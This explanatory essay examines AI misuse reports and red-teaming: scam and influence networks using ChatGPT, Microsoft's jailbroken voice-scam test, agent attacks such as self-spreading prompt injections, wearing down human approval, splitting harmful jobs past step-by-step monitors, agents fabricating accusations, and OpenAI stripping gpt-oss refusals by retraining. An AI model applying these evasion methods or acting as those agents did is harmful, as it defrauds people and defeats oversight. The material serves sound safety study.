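Spam can't have been a complete surprise to OpenAI, because the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, which DevPath's *Navigating Risks* quotes, had listed spam, phishing and fraudulent academic essays among the possible misuses. OpenAI says it failed to anticipate some misuses and anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. For spam, at least, the mistake seems to have been giving it too little priority, since listing harmful uses doesn't help much if the safeguards cover only the most alarming ones.

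Even when OpenAI anticipated the right threat, it was wrong about the form the threat would take. Earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies. OpenAI came to believe that the greater danger might be short posts that amplify misleading content or draw people to it, which a length limit does not prevent.

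OpenAI admits that it was slower to deal with some of the unexpected misuse because it had no clear policy on it. It also found that existing academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the misuse it was seeing. For example, they left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be correlated with misuse. OpenAI built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter training data. It later dropped the API's waiting list, once it was more confident that it could detect misuse and respond to it.

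The fear of propaganda may still have been justified. OpenAI's account doesn't give figures for each kind of misuse, so readers can't tell how rare political operations were. Propagandists also have more reason to hide than people who sell dubious pills. And OpenAI's review of customers' plans may have kept some propagandists away. If so, the prediction looked less accurate because the company had acted on it.

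### Fraud since 2025

OpenAI now publishes regular reports on accounts it has banned. Many describe fraud networks. *Scam operations* (2025), for example, covers groups that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network, very likely operating from Cambodia, that invented a dating agency for Indonesian men. The network used ChatGPT to write advertisements, which it aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist then passed the men on to Telegram, where human operators used ChatGPT to help press them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". OpenAI divides such scams into the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money).

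Much of the network's other use of ChatGPT looked like ordinary office work, such as translating messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analysing accounts and writing daily reports that estimated how much money the scammers could still take from each victim. A second network posed as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. It used the model most often for translation.

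A red team that asked the assistant for a scam letter would have tested only a small part of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing some code or creating a website, which may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A model can't refuse all translation, so developers need to monitor whole accounts to handle such cases, and testing single prompts can't show whether that monitoring works.

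### Influence operations since 2025

The influence operations in OpenAI's reports also mix AI with older methods. The table below compares five from 2026. OpenAI's February report covers the first three. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-styled think tank. The sources for the Latin American operation are two news reports, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI assigned the impact ratings, on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 6.

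| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Known reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina | Articles and batches of comments | Very few reactions on Facebook; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Criticism of the US and its allies in African media | Long articles and social media posts | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
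| Content for Rybar, a Russian network, and seemingly unrelated accounts | Posts, comments and translations | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | High 3 |
| Promotion of the International Burke Institute | Short promotional posts | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| A Russian-run research centre in Latin America | Internal reports to an unknown superior | False claims that prompted fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

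The operation that used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork received the highest rating. Its operators also had the model write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models for campaign material. Much of the centre's published research came from local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

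A small natural experiment in the Rybar case supports Nimmo's point about distribution. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since all the tweets came from the same prompt, audience size explains the gap much better than the writing does.

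In one Iranian operation, ChatGPT did help with distribution, if only a little. According to Antoniuk, the operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to write their pitches to editors, and a good pitch is how an unknown writer reaches an outlet's audience. The comments they generated for social media attracted hardly any attention.

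Google sees much the same on its own services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) finds that influence actors use AI for research, writing and translation, and that none has gained "breakthrough capabilities" from it. Google had not found the resulting text and images in circulation. Elsewhere on the internet, it found a pro-Russian campaign that had probably cloned real journalists' voices. Anthropic also publishes such findings, including its 2025 account of extortion with Claude Code.

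### Limits of company reports

A company sees only what happens on its own service. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local machines. The refusal would count as a success in a safeguard test, but it didn't stop the campaign. The posts OpenAI could find had almost no audience, so the campaign seems to have failed for other reasons.

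Bans have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back a year after OpenAI exposed it. The operation was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

The reports also over-represent careless operators. OpenAI learned about the Chinese campaign because someone pasted the campaign's internal reports into ChatGPT, and a more disciplined team would not have done that. Some investigations began with outside leads, from Meta in the African case and from WhatsApp in the case of a Cambodian fraud network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The number of bans therefore can't show how common misuse is, because it also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and who tipped it off.

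Evidence of harm is weaker still. OpenAI's figures for the dating scam suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but they come from the scammers' own messages. OpenAI says it can't verify them, and scammers who report to a boss may exaggerate. In another famous case, a fake audio recording of a pro-European candidate spread just before Slovakia's 2023 election, which he lost. Boulanin and colleagues note that people still debate whether the recording decided the result.

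Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they may have an interest in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on such data centres, which is a good reason to want outside confirmation, though it doesn't make the finding false, and OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate.

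Journalists can sometimes provide it. After OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute, Fortune (2026) contacted people the institute's website listed as authors. One had not known the site was using her name, and others on the list had died before the institute existed. The institute rejects the claim that it is not a real think tank.

Such checks can confirm only the cases that a company has already found. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. A red team could test this by running a mock influence operation through ordinary accounts, without posting anything, and recording how long the company took to notice.

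## Microsoft's test of a language model for running scams

The dating-agency network that OpenAI banned used a chatbot to greet its victims, but human operators took over to press them for money. Microsoft's AI Red Team tested whether a language model could hold the whole conversation by voice, without a human operator. The team described the test in a January 2025 paper on its work with more than 100 generative AI products.

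Microsoft set up the team in 2018, at first mainly to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool systems that classify data. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the paper draws on 80 operations since 2021. Apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products tested, models 24 per cent, plugins 16 per cent and copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants) 15 per cent.

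The team describes each test under five headings. The system is whatever the team tests, from a bare model to a finished application. The actor is the person the testers pretend to be. The techniques are the steps that person takes. Where possible, the team matches these to public catalogues of attack methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The weakness is what lets the attempt succeed, and the impact is the harm that follows.

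The actor doesn't have to be malicious. In another case from the paper, the team played a distressed person talking to a chatbot. In a third, they played an ordinary user asking an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries, to see whether the generator relied on gender stereotypes.

### A scam call without a scammer

For the scam test, Microsoft imagined a scammer with ordinary access to a leading language model, which it did not name. The scammer had not stolen or retrained the model.

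The team first got past the model's refusals with a jailbreak that misled the model about the task and included some advice on persuasion. It then connected the model to two kinds of program that anyone can obtain. One turned the victim's speech into text for the model, and the other turned the model's replies into realistic human speech, in a tone the scammer could adjust. The resulting system could listen, choose its next argument and answer aloud until the victim left the conversation.

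None of these parts was made for fraud. If the team had tested the speech programs alone, it would have found little to worry about, and the language model alone could only have written a script. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and testing, note in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that a safe model can become dangerous even when someone pairs it only with other safe models. Assembling the parts is no longer much of an obstacle, since products such as ChatGPT's voice mode already combine them.

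In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, this was a plausibility test. Microsoft reported no trial on real people, so the result can't show how many would believe the voice, or how many of those would pay. The team also didn't compare the system with a human caller or a recorded message, so it couldn't measure marginal risk. The test left out finding victims, collecting the money and avoiding the attention of phone companies and banks.

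Without a success rate, Microsoft's test can't show whether the scam would make money. Suppose an automated call costs 50 cents and a successful one brings in $1,000. If one call in 1,000 succeeds, the scammer spends $500 to make $1,000. If only one in 5,000 succeeds, the scammer spends $2,500 to make the same amount and loses money.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, describe this as a general gap in AI evaluation. Most tests measure a system's immediate output, and few measure what happens when people use it. They recommend pairing red-teaming, which finds failures, with field testing, which shows how often those failures occur in regular use. Field-testing a scam on unsuspecting people would be fraud. A developer could instead recruit volunteers who agree to receive test calls at some point over several months, and compare how many give a dummy password to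 an AI caller and how many give it to a human one. But the volunteers may be warier than the people scammers usually reach.

### An old flaw in a video product

In another operation, the team examined a product that used generative AI to process video and relied on an outdated version of a common video-handling component. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. This flaw, called server-side request forgery, has nothing to do with how a language model works, and any website that accepted videos and used the same component could have had it.

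| | Scam test | Video-processing test |
|---|---|---|
| System | A leading language model joined to speech recognition and a synthetic voice | An application that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | A scammer with ordinary access to the model | A malicious user who can upload files |
| Techniques | A jailbreak, then connection to the speech programs | Probing the service, then uploading a crafted video |
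| Weakness | Too little safety training in the model | An outdated component open to request forgery |
| Impact | An automated voice that tries to talk people into a scam | Possible access to internal resources and higher privileges |

The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network, without making the product worse for honest users. No equivalent fix exists for the model in the scam test, because more safety training would leave it just as persuasive. The "weakness" heading fits security testing better than the scam test, because it implies a flaw that can be fixed.

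### Starting from the harm

The team's first lesson for product developers is to work out what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing any attacks. The same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, where a mistake could hurt someone. A model that can't read a code can't follow harmful instructions written in it, so testers can skip that attack, though a more capable model may need the test.

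Because the team started from the harm, it asked what a scammer would need, which included a voice. Testers who start from attacks tend instead to produce a list of clever prompts that work. Starting from the harm also directs testers to simple methods, since the team found that real attackers rarely use the mathematically sophisticated attacks common in academic papers when careful wording will do.

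### What PyRIT automates

The team had so many products to test that it could no longer do everything by hand. Its main tool is PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), which anyone can use for free. PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts, according to Microsoft (2024).

PyRIT sends a system large numbers of test prompts from ready-made collections. It can rewrite them first, for instance by translating or encoding them. It can also run a long conversation in which a second AI model plays the attacker and adapts to each reply, and then score the answers. According to vsriramdas (2026), in the Microsoft blog post *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, by April 2026 it offered more than 53 collections of prompts, more than 70 ways of rewriting them and six attack strategies. Engineers still had to assemble these pieces into a working test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic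 Era* (2026) proposes giving that job to AI agents so that human testers can concentrate on probing.

Repeated attempts help testers estimate how often a language model's refusals fail, since it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. But the percentage also depends on which attacks the testers chose. As Wang and colleagues point out, a team that succeeds with its only jailbreak will report a 100 per cent failure rate. If it also tries 99 that don't work, it will report 1 per cent, though the model is just as vulnerable.

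The Microsoft team still relies on people to decide which harms to look for, to judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine, and to recognise what is offensive or dangerous in a particular culture. PyRIT could have produced thousands of variations on the scam prompt, but a person had to think of giving the model a voice. An automated scorer may also be bad at predicting whether what the model said would deceive a frightened pensioner.

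Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six exercises and found that human testers with limited time tended to return to topics where harmful answers came easily, so harder topics might go untested. Automated testing had a similar problem, because the programs that marked the answers were trained on existing datasets that covered only certain kinds of offensive reply. Combining human and automated testing helps only if the human testers spend their time on what the automated tests can't cover.

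Microsoft has also looked for expertise outside the company, reasoning that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical expertise that red-teaming requires. In July 2026, its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced a network of specialists who would join tests directly, as well as unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents.

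### Testing, repairing and testing again

The team's paper recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. The rounds are repeated because a repair may introduce a new problem and attackers adapt. Since no system will ever be completely safe, the team aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth. This approach suits fraud well, because scammers may go back to hiring callers if they have to find a new jailbreak every week.

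Microsoft has since tried to build these rounds into everyday programming with two free tools, presented in *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026). With RAMPART, engineers turn a red team's finding into a test that runs every time they change the product. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the red team's founder, told CyberScoop (*Meet Rampart and Clarity, Microsoft’s new red team combo AI agents*) that RAMPART had cut the time needed to reproduce, patch and retest flaws from a week to hours. Clarity questions a team about its design before anyone writes code, because Microsoft finds that the most expensive safety failures usually start with a design decision that nobody challenged.

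RAMPART can run a test many times and pass it if, say, the agent behaves safely in at least 80 per cent of runs. That may be reasonable for an occasional error, but it offers little protection against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of producing a harmful result, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. RAMPART's most developed tests address a security problem, instructions that outsiders plant in documents and e-mails, so a developer worried about scammers would have to write more of the tests itself.

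In a September 2026 demonstration, Microsoft tested a billing assistant that was supposed to deal with only one customer's account. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах*, for the Russian technology site iXBT, that the assistant handed over another customer's full record in 12 of 40 relevant conversations, or 30 per cent. Microsoft then added a rule that blocked any action on another customer's account and repeated the tests with the same AI judge. The violation rate fell to 5.9 per cent, and the assistant refused no legitimate requests.

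Measuring refusals separately was a good idea, since an assistant that refused everything would have had a perfect safety score. But the improvement is less certain than it looks, because 5.9 per cent of 40 is not a whole number, so the second run probably counted a different number of conversations. Microsoft also derived the rule from the results of the first run, so a fresh set of tests would have been more convincing. The rule works because the product has one narrow purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no account number it could check to tell a scammer from a salesperson.

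### Agents, alone and in groups

Much of the red team's recent work concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions for a user. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of tests against agents already in use. Testers got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They wore people down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful job into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone will not reveal such chains of steps, and that testers have to follow a task from beginning to end.

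Most of these attacks hijack an agent that serves someone else. So does poisoning the training data of coding agents, which *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) examines. Repurposing changes the value of some safeguards. Asking the user to approve each step gives no protection if the user is the scammer. Splitting the scam into steps remains a problem, because a monitor that checks one step at a time may see only a request for a phone list and then one for a friendly script.

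Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded. In one attack, a single message told an agent to hand over its owner's private data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. A few agents on the platform adopted security practices that limited how far attacks spread.

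Another attack on the platform was closer to repurposing. Without posting anything, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation about another, then nudged a few more to support it. Forty-two agents left 299 comments, and some made up their own evidence. Most of the influence operations in OpenAI's reports struggled to find an audience, but here the agents provided one through the platform's normal posts and votes. Testing a single agent could not have revealed this behavior. Because the audience was made up of other agents, the experiment doesn't show that people would have believed the accusation.

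### Can a red-team exercise assure anyone?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming is too loosely defined for governments and companies to rely on it as much as they do. The six exercises they studied differed in their goals, testers and resources. Some were meant to find a specific danger, but more were meant to find anything "harmful". Only half led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found, and there was no common standard for what to report. They think presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that reassures people without protecting them.

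They propose a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise, and the scam test would leave several unanswered. The team named the actor and the technique, but it did not identify the model or state how many attempts it made, what would have counted as failure, or what the model's developer did about the result.

The best reply is that red-teaming can find problems even though it cannot certify their absence. One working scam system shows that the danger is plausible, however loosely the team defined its method. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and Microsoft's team distinguishes its work from benchmarking and admits that the work will never be complete. These points support the use of red-teaming, but they don't justify a company in citing a red-team exercise as proof that its product is safe. Microsoft's results would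 be easier to judge if the five headings were expanded to include the testers' budget, the number of attempts and the threshold for success.

### How much of the system to test

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that testers concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the people, organisations and other technology around those models. They argue that red-teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a plan, so waiting until a product is finished is too late. They want red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the project needs AI and how someone might turn the result into a weapon.

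Microsoft's work partly addresses the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues, who cite the company's paper in support of it. Only about a quarter of the products in the paper were bare models, both cases in the table went beyond the model, and Clarity includes some of the early questions. But the scam test went no further than the synthetic voice. A wider exercise might have brought in a bank's fraud team, which could have said when it would notice an unusual payment and whether delaying large transfers would prevent more losses than another round of safety training.

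Models are still worth testing separately. Many products may use the same model, so one jailbreak can affect all of them, and the developer of an open-weight model can't know what systems people will build around it. Testing everything at all seven stages would also be expensive. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. A definition that covers business plans, data storage and retirement also worsens the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticise.

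### Whose rules, and which attackers

Wang and colleagues mainly criticise academic research, which they think spends too much effort on abstract ideas of harm and too little on the safety rules of particular products. A violent scene may be acceptable from a writing assistant for novelists but not from a maths tutor for children, so testers need to know which product they are testing and what counts as a breach of its rules.

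They also want tests to represent attackers more realistically. Many studies look for a single message that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, although real users can weaken them gradually over a long conversation. Others allow unlimited attempts, even though a company could ban the account after a few. But if the attacker has the model's weights, a test that forbids retraining underestimates what the attacker could do.

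The Microsoft test does fairly well by this standard. A scammer with a paid account and off-the-shelf speech programs is a believable attacker, and a phone scam takes many turns of conversation. But the team did not report whether the model's provider would have noticed hundreds of similar conversations from one account. Wang and colleagues recommend that red teams test this by trying to finish their task without setting off the monitoring. Fraud needs many calls to be profitable, so catching the account after the tenth call might prevent most of the harm even if the model never refused.

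The emphasis on product rules is harder to accept when testing for repurposing. The developer writes the rules and may leave out a harm that would be expensive to prevent, or one that nobody has thought of. A voice assistant for sales calls could follow its specification and still persuade someone to send money to a criminal. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by also asking testers to probe beyond the specification. They concede that judging the risk to society may require a standard of harm that the developer did not write, though people will disagree about its contents.

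## OpenAI's test of harmful retraining before it released gpt-oss

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change the model itself, unlike Microsoft's imagined scammer, who had ordinary access to a language model and could change only what it read. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

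Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the plan to do so again in March 2025, and in July the company postponed the release indefinitely because of security concerns.

### Why a test of the released version says little

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates measure how a model behaves when someone first downloads it, but not what information it contains, as one of OpenAI's own tests shows. The test requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20 per cent. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI released scored roughly zero because it refused to answer,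 while the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for altered models, cites research in which a few harmful training examples were enough to remove a model's refusals. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a business that adapts a model to its own work may weaken them by accident. People also share altered copies, so others don't have to alter the model themselves. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in July 2026 by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, covers "abliterated" models, whose refusals someone has removed, and reports that they had almost no guardrails.

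External safeguards are no more secure, because users can leave out a content filter that the developer publishes with the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. A test before release therefore has to cover modified versions of the model that users could make later.

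### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It is sensible to focus on this group because an attacker who could build such a model would not need OpenAI's. Those who could not retrain a model themselves would have to rely on copies altered by others.

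The imagined attacker, who can afford to retrain a model, might also be able to afford the final training run needed to build one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of the larger model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumption that the attacker could not build a model therefore depends mostly on their lacking the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

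OpenAI stood in for this attacker, using its most effective training methods and data that a novice would have struggled to assemble. If its staff could not make the model dangerous with these advantages, a less capable group would probably fail too.

This scenario does not cover models that others have already retrained. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method and noted that a biology start-up might do major retraining for its own work and then publish the result. A malicious user could then download a model they could never have afforded to train.

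### How OpenAI retrained the model

OpenAI first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the training strengthens those that score well. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests instead of declining them, as safety training does, much as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had turned MegaSyn's toxicity penalty into a reward. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

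The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, also covers AI that speeds up AI research. They left this area out because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level in it, and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialised questions and answers. Early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI therefore used another of its models, o3, to insert errors into existing procedures, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

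For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges. In these exercises, many from student competitions, a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model had a command line and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that carried solutions to the challenges.

The researchers compared the results with o3's, which OpenAI offered only through its own services. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, and added DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. They had scores from human experts for the biology tests but none for the cybersecurity tests.

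### What the retrained versions could do

The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests. Most are proxy tasks, meaning harmless questions about skills that someone making a biological weapon would also need.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
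| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert; OpenAI also uses a stricter bar of 54% | Lower than both | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Lower | Lower |

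The model was good at explaining biology but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. A novice in a laboratory would need troubleshooting help at least as much as explanations, so the low troubleshooting scores are somewhat reassuring. However, the tests used only written questions, and OpenAI did not test whether novices did better laboratory work with the model than without it.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests on the retrained model. On average it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

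Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. This suggests an attacker with far less than a million dollars could get much of the same benefit. Because the expensive part of the training added relatively little, the result is also more credible as an estimate of the worst case.

Retraining made less difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges, scores rose by less than the margin of error, and the retrained version scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also used five simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack in several steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero unless they received hints, while OpenAI's model card reports that none succeeded even with hints.

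The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in these tests, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to uncover. Web access didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and found something useful in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up on a promising approach too soon. A few weeks of training on hacking exercises may not fix these weaknesses, but a better general-purpose model can overcome them, and models released in 2026 have gone much further in simulated networks.

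### What 367 attempts means

A real attacker can try again after a failure, so Wallace and colleagues report pass@k, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its pass@1 is 10 per cent. The chance that two independent attempts both fail is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so pass@2 is 19 per cent. Pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A user who keeps trying is therefore much more likely to get a solution, even though the model is no better.

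The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, if a model solves one of a test's two challenges half the time and can never solve the other, its pass@1 is 25 per cent and its pass@2 is 37.5 per cent. More attempts can't raise its score above 50 per cent.

OpenAI allowed for repeated mistakes with this formula, where p is the chance of success on one attempt:

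pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is lower, each additional attempt counts for less. If α is 0.5, 16 attempts count as only four independent ones. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would then have about a 34 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, instead of 81 per cent.

The researchers fitted this curve to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a pass@k of 75 per cent. They call the estimate naive, and it is an extrapolation, since OpenAI's standard procedure was to run each challenge 16 times. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it can't solve some of them, as in the example with two challenges, reaching 75 per cent could take far more than 367 attempts or be impossible. But an attacker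 who learned from each failure might need fewer.

Whether making 367 attempts is practical depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think it could be for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, which it can do on its own computers. With an open-weight model, there is also no provider to notice the repeated requests and close the account. But hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention.

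Retrying is most useful when success is easy to recognise. Solving a hacking challenge reveals a flag, so the attacker knows which of the 367 attempts worked. A novice with 367 different answers to a biology question might have to test them in a laboratory to find out which was right. The researchers tried having several copies of the biology model vote on the answer, but it didn't improve the model's scores.

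### The argument for release

OpenAI considered both absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the harm people could do with a model, regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk is the harm the model adds to what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to make a poison has a high absolute risk, but its marginal risk is close to zero if ten other models that anyone can download explain it equally well.

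OpenAI's framework calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The argument for releasing gpt-oss then runs as follows:

1. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so developers should judge it by its most dangerous retrained version.
2. OpenAI's retraining brought out roughly as much harmful ability as a skilled attacker could.
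3. Test scores are a good enough guide to real danger.
4. The retrained versions generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.
5. On most biology tests, an existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss.
6. So gpt-oss is not a High-capability model, and releasing it adds little to the danger that already exists.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after retraining. OpenAI released the models on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release them. They no longer mention the decision in the abstract of the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and say there only that the results led them to believe the new harm was limited.

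The claim that OpenAI found the worst version of its model is weaker than the case for judging the model by that version, which is hard to dispute. Its researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they didn't try to put back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Attackers also have more time, and the methods they apply to weights published in 2025 could include ones invented in 2027, which OpenAI couldn't test.

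Test scores don't measure everything that makes a model useful to a criminal. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to retrain and run, and how often it makes things up. These can matter as much as a few points on a biology test. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. If a rival model with the same scores needs a rack of servers, gpt-oss gives the same ability to many more people.

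"Below o3" also meant below a model that was itself close to the High threshold, according to METR. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used at the time, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, OpenAI had already begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### The rivals that nobody retrained

OpenAI retrained its own model but not the three open-weight rivals. It used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals and mostly tested them without a web browser. Wallace and colleagues accept that they therefore underestimated what the rivals could do.

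This apparent flaw strengthens the case for release. The comparison gave gpt-oss an advantage, so any rival that matched it was probably at least as capable. With equal retraining, the rivals might have moved ahead, and gpt-oss would then have added even less risk. But the shortcut meant that nobody learned how dangerous the rivals were, even though anyone could already download them.

The results on TroubleshootingBench are harder for OpenAI to explain, because both the original gpt-oss and the retrained version did significantly better than the rival models. The test uses procedures that PhD scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not online, so models can't have memorised the answers. It is arguably the best of the four tests of practical help. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability, which is more accurate than saying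 that it adds none.

The result also depended on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with its retrained model. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, so the same scores would have indicated a higher marginal risk if OpenAI had finished its tests a little earlier.

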